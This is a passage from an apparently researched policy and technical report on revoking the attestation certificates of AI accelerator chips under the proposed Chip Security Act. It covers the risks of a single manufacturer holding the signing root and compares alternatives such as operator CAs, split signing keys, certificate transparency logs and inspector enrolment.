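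The reporting duty has also become weaker. Rehman quotes the text that a House committee approved in March, under which Commerce's final rule "includes" a duty to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. In the June text, the rule "may include" one. Owners would first get reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. That time matters for revocation because a failed check could mean a smuggled chip or a broken network cable. If a manufacturer revoked certificates on the first missed signal, most of them would belong to chips with bad connections.

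Commerce could also keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and require designers, sellers, distributors and others to supply the information. If those records included each chip's public key, they would help with the first step, where most smuggling cases stall. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory.

The June text doesn't require anyone to revoke a certificate or refuse service to a diverted chip. It doesn't cover general-purpose processors, so it wouldn't affect Intel's and AMD's processor certificates, and it doesn't apply to chips inside the United States.

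### The clause about kill switches

The June text has a list of things that the Act doesn't direct Commerce to do. One is to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area.)

This item stops anyone from reading the Act as an instruction to require a kill switch. It doesn't stop a manufacturer from adding one voluntarily, and another item on the same list preserves any other enforcement powers Commerce has. The wording is therefore narrower than the explicit ban described by CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill.

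A court could read the clause as covering revocation or not. A revoked chip keeps running, so revocation isn't a kill switch in the usual sense. But the chip can no longer pass attestation, and a company that sells confidential computing would reasonably call that a loss of functionality. Congress would have to mention certificates to avoid the dispute.

The bill's opponents had reason to be suspicious. The 2025 Senate text directed Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interpreted this as slowing them down or switching them off. The June text drops the study requirement and adds the kill-switch clause.

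### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the official record reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The House passed its annual defence bill on 22 July. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version already included the Chip Security Act and two related bills on chip exports.

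Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* in early December that House and Senate leaders had agreed to put all three in the final defence bill, with minimal changes. The last approval came from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. At that point, the leaders hadn't released the final text and Congress hadn't passed the bill. Enactment is likely, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the June deadlines survive, Commerce's rule would be due around the end of 2027.

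The bill's co-sponsor, Bill Foster, plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would make each advanced chip verify an operating licence, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. His plan is similar to the licensing schemes that Petrie and CNAS proposed.

### Supporters, NVIDIA and China

Supporters point first to smuggling. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that if the United States exports advanced chips, it needs confidence that they don't reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)). CAIS Action Fund adds that better tracking would allow more exports to friendly countries. It describes timed signals that locate a chip to within about 50 miles and notes that prototypes already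 run on H100s.

CAIS Action Fund also plays down the privacy risk, arguing that companies would hold the location data and tell the government only about credible evidence of diversion. That is hard to reconcile with the text, which would let Commerce record the location and user of every covered chip, though Commerce might not use that power.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, NVIDIA's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." He acknowledges that they put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to a request for comment. Infeasibility looks like the weakest objection now that NVIDIA has made its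 own tracking software compulsory for some customers. Other trade associations object that the requirements could make American chips less competitive, which is harder to dismiss because a foreign buyer with a choice might prefer a chip that no American agency tracks.

The White House recommended location verification in July 2025, but in August 2026 Semafor reported that the White House opposed the three bills. By November it was giving lawmakers technical advice without endorsing the bills.

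On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful AI chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with US rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features, and claims by American AI experts that NVIDIA already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors.

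Five days later, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, published the post that gave the company its slogan against backdoors, kill switches and spyware. He argued that hackers and hostile governments could exploit a built-in control. He accepted features that the user controls, such as a phone's "find my phone" service.

Revocation fits neither side of Reber's distinction. It isn't a backdoor, because it gives no one access to the chip, but the user doesn't control it either. NVIDIA can already revoke a GPU's certificate without asking the owner. A Chinese company that attests only its own machines could ignore a revocation by running a verifier that skips the status check. A Chinese company that sold confidential computing to foreign customers would depend on NVIDIA's continued approval, and the US government could use that dependence by putting pressure on NVIDIA.

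### Revoking the wrong chip

Suppose a hosting company in Frankfurt buys 16 used H100s from a reseller, unaware that they came from a front company. The chips pass attestation and work normally for a year. Then investigators get the front company's order records and ask NVIDIA to revoke every chip listed in them.

The hosting company did nothing wrong, and its GPUs are in a country the controls do not target. Revocation would end its confidential-computing business on those machines but would not affect the smugglers, who have already been paid. A notice explaining the revocation could also create a legal problem for the company, because General Prohibition Ten applies to people who know about a violation. After reading the notice, the company might need Commerce's permission to keep using the GPUs or to sell them.

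Clerical mistakes would be common in a large campaign. If NVIDIA revoked the certificates of all 140,000 chips in the estimate for 2024, and 0.5% of the serial numbers led to the wrong key, it would revoke

$$140{,}000 \times 0.005 = 700$$

innocent chips and miss 700 smuggled ones. CBO expects Commerce to need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff for the whole Chip Security Act. If each appeal took one person one day, 700 of them would occupy all ten for 70 working days.

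The owners of those 700 chips would have trouble proving the mistake. In the earlier example of swapped factory records, NVIDIA revokes working chip B instead of missing chip A. B's owner can challenge the chip and show that its label says B. But a smuggler with A in a warehouse could make the same argument after using a hair dryer to move B's label onto it. The owner needs evidence from before the theft, such as the server maker's parts list or a stored attestation report showing that the revoked key was at the owner's site while A was still at its own site.

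Export rulings can also change or turn out to be wrong. The Houston defendants admitted smuggling H200s, among other chips, and the Trump administration later allowed H200 sales to China case by case. An H200 smuggled in 2024 was still exported illegally, but there is less reason to keep it out of use when Commerce has licensed identical chips for the same country. In other cases, the owner may dispute that a licence was needed, or a foreign government may consider the transfer legal.

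A manufacturer shouldn't settle those disputes, because it lacks the authority and profits when a used chip leaves the market and the owner buys a new one. Commerce's procedures give owners limited help. They let people appeal many administrative decisions to an under secretary, normally within 45 days. But export-control decisions are exempt from the ordinary federal law on judicial review, and the June text extends that exemption to the Chip Security Act. It also extends confidentiality rules that could keep evidence from the owner. If NVIDIA revoked a certificate on its own initiative, the owner would have no Commerce decision to appeal.

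### What notice, appeal and reinstatement would need

The CA/Browser Forum, a body of web CAs and browser makers, already has rules for revoking public websites' certificates in its Baseline Requirements. A CA must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if it gets evidence that the private key has leaked, and within five days for various other problems, such as misuse. Anyone can report a problem. The CA must investigate within 24 hours and send preliminary findings to the certificate's holder and the person who complained. When it decides how soon to revoke within the deadline, it should consider the harm that revocation would cause and who made the complaint.

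| | Website certificate | Accelerator's factory certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Does the issuer know the holder? | Yes, the holder is its customer | Only the first buyer |
| Can the holder go elsewhere? | Yes, to another CA, often within minutes | No, only the manufacturer can vouch for the key |
| Can the issuer suspend the certificate? | No, the rules forbid it | Yes, with a hold |
| Who disciplines the issuer? | Browser makers, who can stop trusting it | Nobody in a comparable position |

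The web rules give certificate holders no right of appeal, and mostly don't need to, because a holder can install a new certificate. But 24 hours can be too little time to do that. In July 2024, DigiCert, a large CA, told customers to replace more than 83,000 certificates within a day because of a flaw in how it had checked that they controlled their domains. Alegeus, which processes health payments, got a US court to temporarily block the revocation of its certificates, and DigiCert gave customers with exceptional difficulties a few more days. Owners of revoked GPUs can't install a replacement certificate, so they need a stronger right to object.

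A hold is better than permanent revocation for diverted or stolen chips, because a successful appeal can reverse it. Permanent revocation should be for extracted keys and scrapped chips.

Notifying a chip's holder is difficult because the manufacturer may not know who has the chip. It could write to the first buyer and to any account that has recently queried the certificate's status. It could also publish a reason code for diversion, though X.509 does not define one. Investigators will sometimes want to delay the notice to avoid alerting a smuggler. An official outside the investigation should approve each delay and set an end date.

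Appeals against a hold need two routes. The manufacturer can correct a mistake in its own records within days, given the right evidence. A dispute about export law should go to the Commerce Department and be decided by someone who didn't request the hold. Both routes should be quick, because if each GPU earned $2 an hour from confidential work, wrongly holding 1,000 of them would cost $48,000 a day in revenue.

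A reinstatement takes as long to reach verifiers as a revocation does, so a GPU could keep failing verification for up to a day after NVIDIA lifted a hold. A machine on a list like Intel's could keep failing for up to a month. In the meantime, the manufacturer could give the owner a signed letter to show customers, but the customers' verifiers would still reject the machine until someone updated the list or made an exception.

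Commerce could make reinstatement for the Frankfurt company conditional on regular location checks. The GPUs could then run again where they are, and a later move to China would be easier to detect.

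## What are the risks of one manufacturer holding the root, and what could replace it?

Only the manufacturer can vouch for a chip's factory key, so the owner cannot switch to another CA. If NVIDIA, Intel or AMD loses a signing key, receives a court order, has an outage or closes a service, the problem affects everyone who relies on its chips.

### When someone steals a signing key

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one that covered every google.com address. DigiNotar found some of them in July and revoked those, but did not disclose the break-in. Somebody then used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, counted queries about that certificate from roughly 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them Iranian.

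The false certificate passed the ordinary checks in every browser. It was discovered in late August only because Chrome had a built-in list of the CAs that Google's sites used, and an Iranian user asked on a Google forum why Chrome was showing a warning. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar's roots, and the company was bankrupt within a month.

If a thief took a key from an accelerator manufacturer, the consequences would depend on which key it was:

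| Stolen key | What the thief can do | What a verifier notices | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Certify invented intermediates, and through them any number of fake chips | Nothing, unless it keeps a list of known intermediates | Put a new root in every verifier and re-sign the genuine intermediates |
| Facility intermediate | Certify fake chips that appear to come from one site | Nothing, until the manufacturer revokes the intermediate | Issue a new certificate for every genuine chip from that site |
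| Firmware-signing key | Get altered firmware to run on real chips | An unknown firmware hash, if unchangeable code takes the measurement | Sign new firmware with another key and block the old key in each chip's fuses |

A stolen root key does the most damage, but a stolen facility key may be harder to recover from. On an H100, NVIDIA could sign the same intermediate keys with a new root and ship the new certificates in a driver update, much as Google repaired the Chromecasts. Verifiers that trusted the old root would accept fakes until their owners updated them. If a facility key is stolen, every genuine chip from that site needs a new certificate, and some devices store the old one in write-protected memory.

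DigiNotar couldn't be sure it had found every false certificate, so it changed its status server to return "revoked" for any certificate it had no record of. A GPU manufacturer could try the same, but an OCSP request identifies a certificate only by its issuer and serial number. A thief with the facility key could copy the serial number of a real GPU's certificate into a false certificate for his own key, and the server would return "good". In a Caliptra chip's certificate, the serial number is a hash of the public key, so a verifier that recalculated the hash would detect the false certificate.

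NVIDIA has lost signing keys before, though they were less sensitive and couldn't certify a GPU. In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into its network and published two certificates for signing Windows software, along with their private keys. Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with them because it accepts some old signatures to keep old hardware working. Security researchers soon found malware with NVIDIA's signature. An expiry date offers little protection if the software checking the certificate ignores it. Blocking the certificates would also have blocked genuine older drivers.

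Losing a firmware-signing key is worse when the hardware depends on that key. In 2023, extortionists published files stolen from the PC maker MSI, and the security company Binarly found firmware-signing keys among them, including keys for Intel's Boot Guard. Boot Guard checks a PC's first firmware against a key whose hash the PC maker has burned into fuses, so MSI couldn't give those machines a new key. Malicious firmware signed with the old key would pass the check.

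### When a government orders the manufacturer to help

A court can order a company to hand over a key, even one that is well protected from theft. In 2013, a US court ordered Lavabit, a small encrypted email company, to hand over the private key that protected all its customers' connections, because the FBI was investigating one customer. The owner was under orders not to tell anyone. He gave up the key after a judge began fining him $5,000 a day, then shut the company. In 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write and sign software to help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after it got into the phone another way, so no appeal court ruled on whether a manufacturer can be made to sign something.

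*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* raises the same worry about Intel and AMD. It argues that a national security letter, a US government demand for records that usually comes with a gag order, could make a processor company disclose the signing keys of individual machines, though it calls this speculative. It counts more than 11,000 such letters in 2023. US law limits the letters to certain customer records, so an order like Lavabit's is a more plausible way to obtain the keys. There is better support for the idea that the companies hold the keys, since Intel's registration service can keep a copy of a server's platform keys.

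A verifier wouldn't notice a compelled signature, because it would be made with the manufacturer's real key. But the government would also need the cloud company's help to divert the customer's data to a fake machine or copy it in transit. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing, saying that the technology is meant to make compelled disclosure too expensive, because a single whistleblower could ruin a cloud business. According to the essay, though, this depends on the country, and a company operating under another legal system may have less room to resist.

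Governments can also make a CA withdraw its services. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions left many Russian websites unable to renew certificates from Western CAs, and the Russian government set up its own CA. Most browsers didn't trust it, so visitors had to use a Russian browser or install the new root themselves. If a country were cut off from NVIDIA's status service, its verifiers would detect the cutoff because their queries would fail. The country could set up a substitute service, but customers abroad could reject it.

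### When the issuer's server fails

On 12 November 2020, many Mac users' apps took minutes to open or wouldn't open at all. The Mac's operating system checked with an Apple server whether each developer's certificate had been revoked, and that server had become very slow on the day of a big software release. Macs with no internet connection were unaffected, because Apple had designed them to skip the check if they couldn't reach the server. Apple hadn't planned for a server that accepted the connection but hardly responded.

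NVIDIA's verifier fails attestation if it can't get a certificate's revocation status, so it cannot distinguish an outage from an attack. A customer can rely on saved verification data for at most a day for a GPU and up to 30 days for an Intel server.

*Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026), a draft from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes GPU attestation without a vendor's service as on vendors' roadmaps but not yet available in managed cloud offerings. It advises customers who refuse to depend on a vendor's service to treat GPU evidence as unavailable.

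### When the manufacturer closes the service

Intel's first remote attestation system for SGX used a scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). Each processor had its own signing key that belonged to a group, and a signature showed only that some member of the group had made it. This protected the privacy of PC owners, but it made Intel part of every check:

1. The processor signed its report with its group key and encrypted the signature so that only Intel could read it.
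2. The relying party sent the report to a web service that Intel ran.
3. Intel's service checked it and returned a signed verdict.

Intel shut down all versions of this service on 2 April 2025. Its stated reason was that many processors that used EPID were past the end of their servicing life, while newer ones support only the certificate-based method with PCKs. Intel had given customers the date in advance in its *End of Life Announcement* and had restricted the test version of the service in September 2024.

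The closure didn't change the processors, but those that supported only EPID could no longer be verified remotely. Intel had listed all its consumer processors with SGX, and its Xeon E line, as supporting EPID. A relying party would have seen a failed connection and received no verdict on the processor. Nobody else could take over the checking, because the reports were encrypted so that only Intel could read them.

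Intel's replacement is less fragile. Intel says data-centre customers had moved to it because it gave them more control and made them less reliant on Intel's infrastructure. A customer can run the whole verification service on its own premises, but the service still needs fresh revocation lists and version data from Intel, which also retires old versions of the service that supplies them. *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3* gave customers until 30 April 2026 to stop using two old versions of this certificate service, six months longer than Intel had first allowed.

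Intel can also end attestation for a processor while the service stays open. When a product's servicing period ends, Intel stops assessing it for security flaws. At the next round of security updates, Intel marks the product in its version data so that it can no longer get any positive attestation result, even if the machine's certificate has years left to run.

NVIDIA's GPUs are more exposed to a service closure than Intel's servers, because the GPUs' certificates are permanent and need a status service indefinitely. If NVIDIA wanted to close the service for an old generation, it could first publish a final signed list of revoked chips. Customers could keep using that list, but it would not cover keys stolen later.

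### Which failures each alternative removes

| Alternative | Stolen manufacturer's key | Court order | Outage or closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own CA | Protects chips enrolled before the theft | Protects chips enrolled before the order | Identity checks continue; firmware values still come from the manufacturer |
| A second, independent signature | Stops fakes unless the thief gets both keys | Helps if the other signer is out of the court's reach | Makes both more likely to cause trouble |
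| A signing key split among several holders | Stops a thief who gets too few shares | Helps if the holders are in different countries | Helps with an outage if some holders can be absent |
| A public log of certificates | Exposes fakes, though perhaps late | Might expose them | Copies of the log survive |
| A shared ledger of roots | Makes it quicker to replace a root | No help | The list of roots survives |
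| An outside observer | Makes insider abuse harder | Makes secrecy harder | No help |

### The operator's own CA

An operator that certifies its chips under its own CA needs to trust the manufacturer only at enrolment. The Open Compute Project calls this trust "point-in-time". If someone breaks into the manufacturer's CA later, verifiers that use the operator's root can keep accepting the chips already in the fleet.

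Suppose an operator enrols 8,000 GPUs in 2026 and another 2,000 between March and September 2027. In September, the manufacturer discovers that someone stole one of its facility keys in March. The 8,000 are unaffected, but any of the 2,000 could be fake, so the operator has to check them again by hand. It can tell the two groups apart only if it recorded when it enrolled each chip and the manufacturer can date the theft. The Open Compute Project suggests that operators use other evidence besides the manufacturer's certificate when they enrol a chip. Delivery records and a look inside the box would be obvious candidates.

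Verifiers that check only the operator's certificate chain don't see the manufacturer's revocations. If a researcher extracts a key from one of the operator's chips and the manufacturer revokes that chip's certificate, these verifiers will still accept the chip. The operator therefore needs to track the manufacturer's revocations and copy the relevant ones into its own system. An owner of smuggled chips could choose not to, and its attestation system would keep working whatever the manufacturer revoked.

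Outside customers still gain little, because they would have to trust the operator's CA.

### A second signature, or one signature from several holders

A manufacturer could have an independent party, such as a testing laboratory, countersign each chip's certificate. Verifiers would accept a chip only if both signatures were valid. To forge a certificate, a thief would have to break into both organisations, and a government would have to compel both. But either organisation could stop the chip from passing attestation by going offline, revoking by mistake or closing. If verifiers accepted either signature instead, outages would matter less, but a thief would need only the key that was easier to steal.

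The laboratory's signature adds protection only if the laboratory does its own checks. If it signs whatever list the factory sends, a thief who can add to the list gets both signatures.

Buying from several manufacturers seems like a simpler way to check results without relying on one root, but it makes secrets harder to protect. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* makes this point about operators. If several of them run the same calculation, one honest operator is enough to reveal a false result, but each operator that holds a secret is another place where it can leak. Likewise, a hospital that copied its records to machines from three manufacturers would give an attacker three roots to try.

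A manufacturer can also keep one root key but split it, so that nobody ever has all of it. The Schnorr equation $s = k + ed$ makes this fairly easy. Two holders have private numbers $d_1$ and $d_2$ that add up to $d$. Each picks its own random number, they add $k_1G$ and $k_2G$ to get $R$, and each calculates

$$s_1 = k_1 + ed_1 \qquad s_2 = k_2 + ed_2$$

The sum $s_1 + s_2$ equals $(k_1 + k_2) + e(d_1 + d_2)$, which is an ordinary signature under the ordinary public key, so verifiers don't need to change anything. In practical versions, the holders also commit to their random points before revealing them, so that neither can choose its own to cheat the other.

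A scheme can also work when one holder is missing. For example, if the private key is 5 and a randomly chosen number is 4, three holders could get the shares $5 + 4 = 9$, $5 + 8 = 13$ and $5 + 12 = 17$. The first two can work out the key as $2 \times 9 - 13 = 5$, and the first and third as $(3 \times 9 - 17)/2 = 5$. Real schemes use arithmetic that wraps around, so that one share alone reveals nothing about the key, and the holders combine partial signatures without ever calculating the key. If each holder is unreachable 1% of the time, independently of the others, any two of the three can sign 99.97% of the time. Requiring all three would lower that to about 97%.

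NVIDIA's chain uses ECDSA, whose signing keys are harder to split among several holders because the signing equation divides by a secret random number. An easier protection is to keep the key whole inside a hardware security module (HSM) and require several people to unlock it. The body that signs the root of the internet's domain name system does this, with at least three of seven outside volunteers present at each public ceremony.

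Either method suits a root key, which the manufacturer uses a few times a year. Both are harder to use for facility keys, which sign every chip that comes off the line, on a network cut off from the outside. A factory can't wait for a signer in another country each time.

### Public logs of certificates

After DigiNotar, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that Chrome now requires for website certificates. A CA submits each certificate to logs that anyone can read and nobody can alter undetected. Each log's operator hashes the certificates in pairs, keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left, and signs that hash. To show that one certificate is among 4 million, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash for each level, which takes 22 hashes of 32 bytes, or 704 bytes.

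A verifier that required such a proof would reject a false GPU certificate that the thief had kept out of the log. If the thief logged it, someone might notice. On the web, a website's owner can do this because it knows which certificates it ordered, as Google does for google.com. For GPUs, only the manufacturer knows which chips it made. Its staff could find the extra entry after a theft, but if a government had ordered the manufacturer to sign the certificate, outsiders would see one more GPU among millions. An owner could still watch the log for a second certificate with the serial number of a chip it already has.

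A full log would also reveal the manufacturer's monthly output, which it probably wouldn't want competitors to see. It could avoid that by logging only its roots and intermediates. There are few of these, so customers could read the whole list, and anyone who used a stolen root key to create a new intermediate would have to log it publicly. This smaller log would not reveal misuse of a stolen facility key.

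### A shared ledger of roots

Matter, a standard that lets smart-home devices from different makers work together, covers hundreds of manufacturers. Every Matter device has a factory certificate that leads up to a root, and many manufacturers have their own roots. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, the industry body behind the standard, lists the approved roots in a shared database called the Distributed Compliance Ledger, and several organisations run copies of it. A new root takes effect only after one of the ledger's trustees proposes it and enough of the others approve. When a phone sets up a new lock, it checks the lock's certificate chain against the ledger's list.

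With a ledger like this for accelerators, verifiers would not each have to collect roots from the various web pages of NVIDIA, Intel and AMD. If a root key were stolen, the trustees could remove that root for everyone at once. They would also have to decide whether to include Huawei's root, which nobody has to decide collectively today.

But the ledger records only which roots are approved. Anything an approved root signs still passes verification, so NVIDIA would have the same power over its own chips as before.

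### Apple's outside observer

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for an iPhone, gives one company more control than NVIDIA's arrangement does, because Apple designs the chips, signs their certificates and runs the data centres. Apple tries to compensate with a procedure it described in 2024. Before it seals each server and turns on a tamper switch, it inventories the components and takes high-resolution images of them. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare records from separate sources while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys only after these checks, and iPhones refuse to send data to a server without one.

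An insider who wanted to certify a fake server would have to fool the other teams and the observer. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out in *Mind the Gap* that outsiders still can't check the hardware. A chip manufacturer could adapt the idea at less cost by having an auditor compare the number of certificates with the number of chips made. If the factory delivered 10,000 chips and scrapped 300, the CA should have signed at most 10,300 certificates, and the auditor could report any surplus.

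### A second root from the data centre

Some researchers want the data centre's operator to vouch for the machine alongside the manufacturer. Their main concern is physical attacks such as TEE.fail. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose a protocol, Data Center Execution Assurance, that links an Intel processor's report to a TPM certified by the cloud company. On a server that a customer has rented whole, it works like this:

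1. The server starts with an Intel feature that measures the firmware, the host's operating system and the software that manages virtual machines, and records the results in the physical TPM.
2. The TPM creates a signing key that works only while those records match an approved set.
3. The protected virtual machine puts a hash of that key in its own report, which leads up to Intel's root.
4. The verifier sends nonces, gets a report from each side and compares the start-up measurements that appear in both.

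If an attacker runs the virtual machine in a basement and uses a TPM report from a real cloud server, either the virtual machine's report will contain the wrong key or the TPM will refuse to sign. Rezabek and colleagues built a version on Google's Intel servers and found little slowdown.

The protocol would not protect a verifier if Intel's root were broken. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach state that it assumes the hardware roots of both the processor and the TPM are sound. It is meant to keep customers off machines where somebody might extract a key. It also assumes the cloud company won't tamper with its own servers, on the reasoning that a scandal would hurt the company more than tampering could benefit it. AMD's processors don't yet record start-up measurements in the form the protocol needs, and cloud companies have to give customers access to the TPM, which some may not want to do.

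Microsoft's cloud already gives customers something like a second root. A protected virtual machine on Azure has a virtual TPM whose certificate traces back to Microsoft, and a processor report that traces back to Intel or AMD. Secret, the blockchain network that the WireTap researchers joined with a forged report, now admits Azure servers automatically based on Microsoft's signature. Other servers need an approved entry or a vote.

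Intel's ownership endorsements are simpler and cover only who owns the machine. They also depend on Intel more than they appear to, because a cloud company relies on a manifest signed by Intel to tell which processors a machine's identifier refers to, according to Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*. Both approaches rely on the data centre's inventory, so a server that an employee stole from the building could keep passing checks until somebody reset it, its endorsement expired or the company updated its records.

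### The Proof of Cloud registry

Proof of Cloud is also the name of an alliance that keeps a registry of machines its members have vouched for, so that customers don't have to rely on the hosting company alone. Its members are mostly blockchain and privacy companies. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* lists iExec itself, Secret Network, Phala Network, Automata, Primus, Nillion, zkP2P, Oasis, Flashbots, zkVerify and Aleph Cloud, though the essay on permissionless TEEs describes Automata as not yet a member.

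The registry links a processor's permanent identifier to the facility where it runs, and several members must check and sign each entry. zkVerify (2025) describes the first ceremony, held at a blockchain conference, where members attested five machines hosted by OVH and Leaseweb. They sent the machines random challenges, checked the Intel reports as they came in and compared hashes of the results.

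A customer uses the registry through a server that the alliance publishes as open-source code. According to Proof of Cloud's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server*, the server checks the signature on an Intel or AMD report, extracts the machine's identifier and looks it up in lists of approved and revoked machines. A machine on both lists counts as revoked. An approved machine gets a signed token with its identifier, a label, the time and its software measurements. The server can be set to require signatures from several members for each token.

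According to the essay, only the lowest of three planned levels worked in 2026, the one in which people witness the machine. The other two, continuous monitoring and a cryptographic link like the one Rezabek and colleagues propose, were still only planned. zkVerify describes a public registry that anyone can inspect, but the essay reports finding no way to search it. Checking machines one at a time also doesn't scale, since checking five took a ceremony and a large AI data centre has tens of thousands of processors.

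The alliance builds the revocation list into the server's software image, so a copy set up in March won't list a machine revoked in April until the server's owner installs a newer image. The registry also covers only processors, so a customer can learn about the building a GPU is in only through the processor beside it.

The alliance also has a conflict of interest, since some of its members sell services that run on the machines they approve. Requiring several signatures helps only if the signers don't all have the same reason to approve a machine. Witnesses also can't tell whether somebody copied a machine's key before they arrived. Even so, the list gives customers better evidence about a server than a valid Intel report alone.

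### Chips that nobody vouched for

All these alternatives depend on the manufacturer having certified the chip or a person having inspected it. Without either, an operator's CA can sign a public key, a log can record it and trustees can approve it, but none of these steps would show whether the private key is in a GPU or on a laptop.

New hardware wouldn't remove this limit, because somebody would still have to establish which public key belongs to which chip. The essay describes research on chips that regenerate their key from tiny variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy, and on open designs that people can examine without damaging the chip. These could make keys much harder to steal and reduce the need to trust a factory, but the researchers expect the work to take years.

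Suppose a data centre has 500 accelerators from a manufacturer that went bankrupt before it signed any certificates. An inspector could still enrol them, if they have keys:

1. He identifies the chip by its markings and, if it matters enough, by imaging the die.
2. He puts it in a computer he brought himself, with no network connection, so that nothing can pass his nonce to another machine.
3. He sends the nonce, checks the signed reply and records the public key.
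4. He times a calculation that only this kind of accelerator could finish so quickly.
5. He signs a certificate for the key under his own CA.

The internet standards community has begun to describe evidence of this sort. *Proof of Position for Auditor managed Endorsements* (Richardson, 2025) starts from the fact that a device can't detect some things about itself, such as its position in a cabinet, and that a human auditor may have to go and look.

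The inspector's certificate would be good evidence that the key was in that chip on that day. It couldn't rule out copies elsewhere, because a copy made before the inspection would produce equally valid signatures. A chip with no key would need a separate security chip fixed to its board, and the inspector would be certifying the security chip and its attachment.
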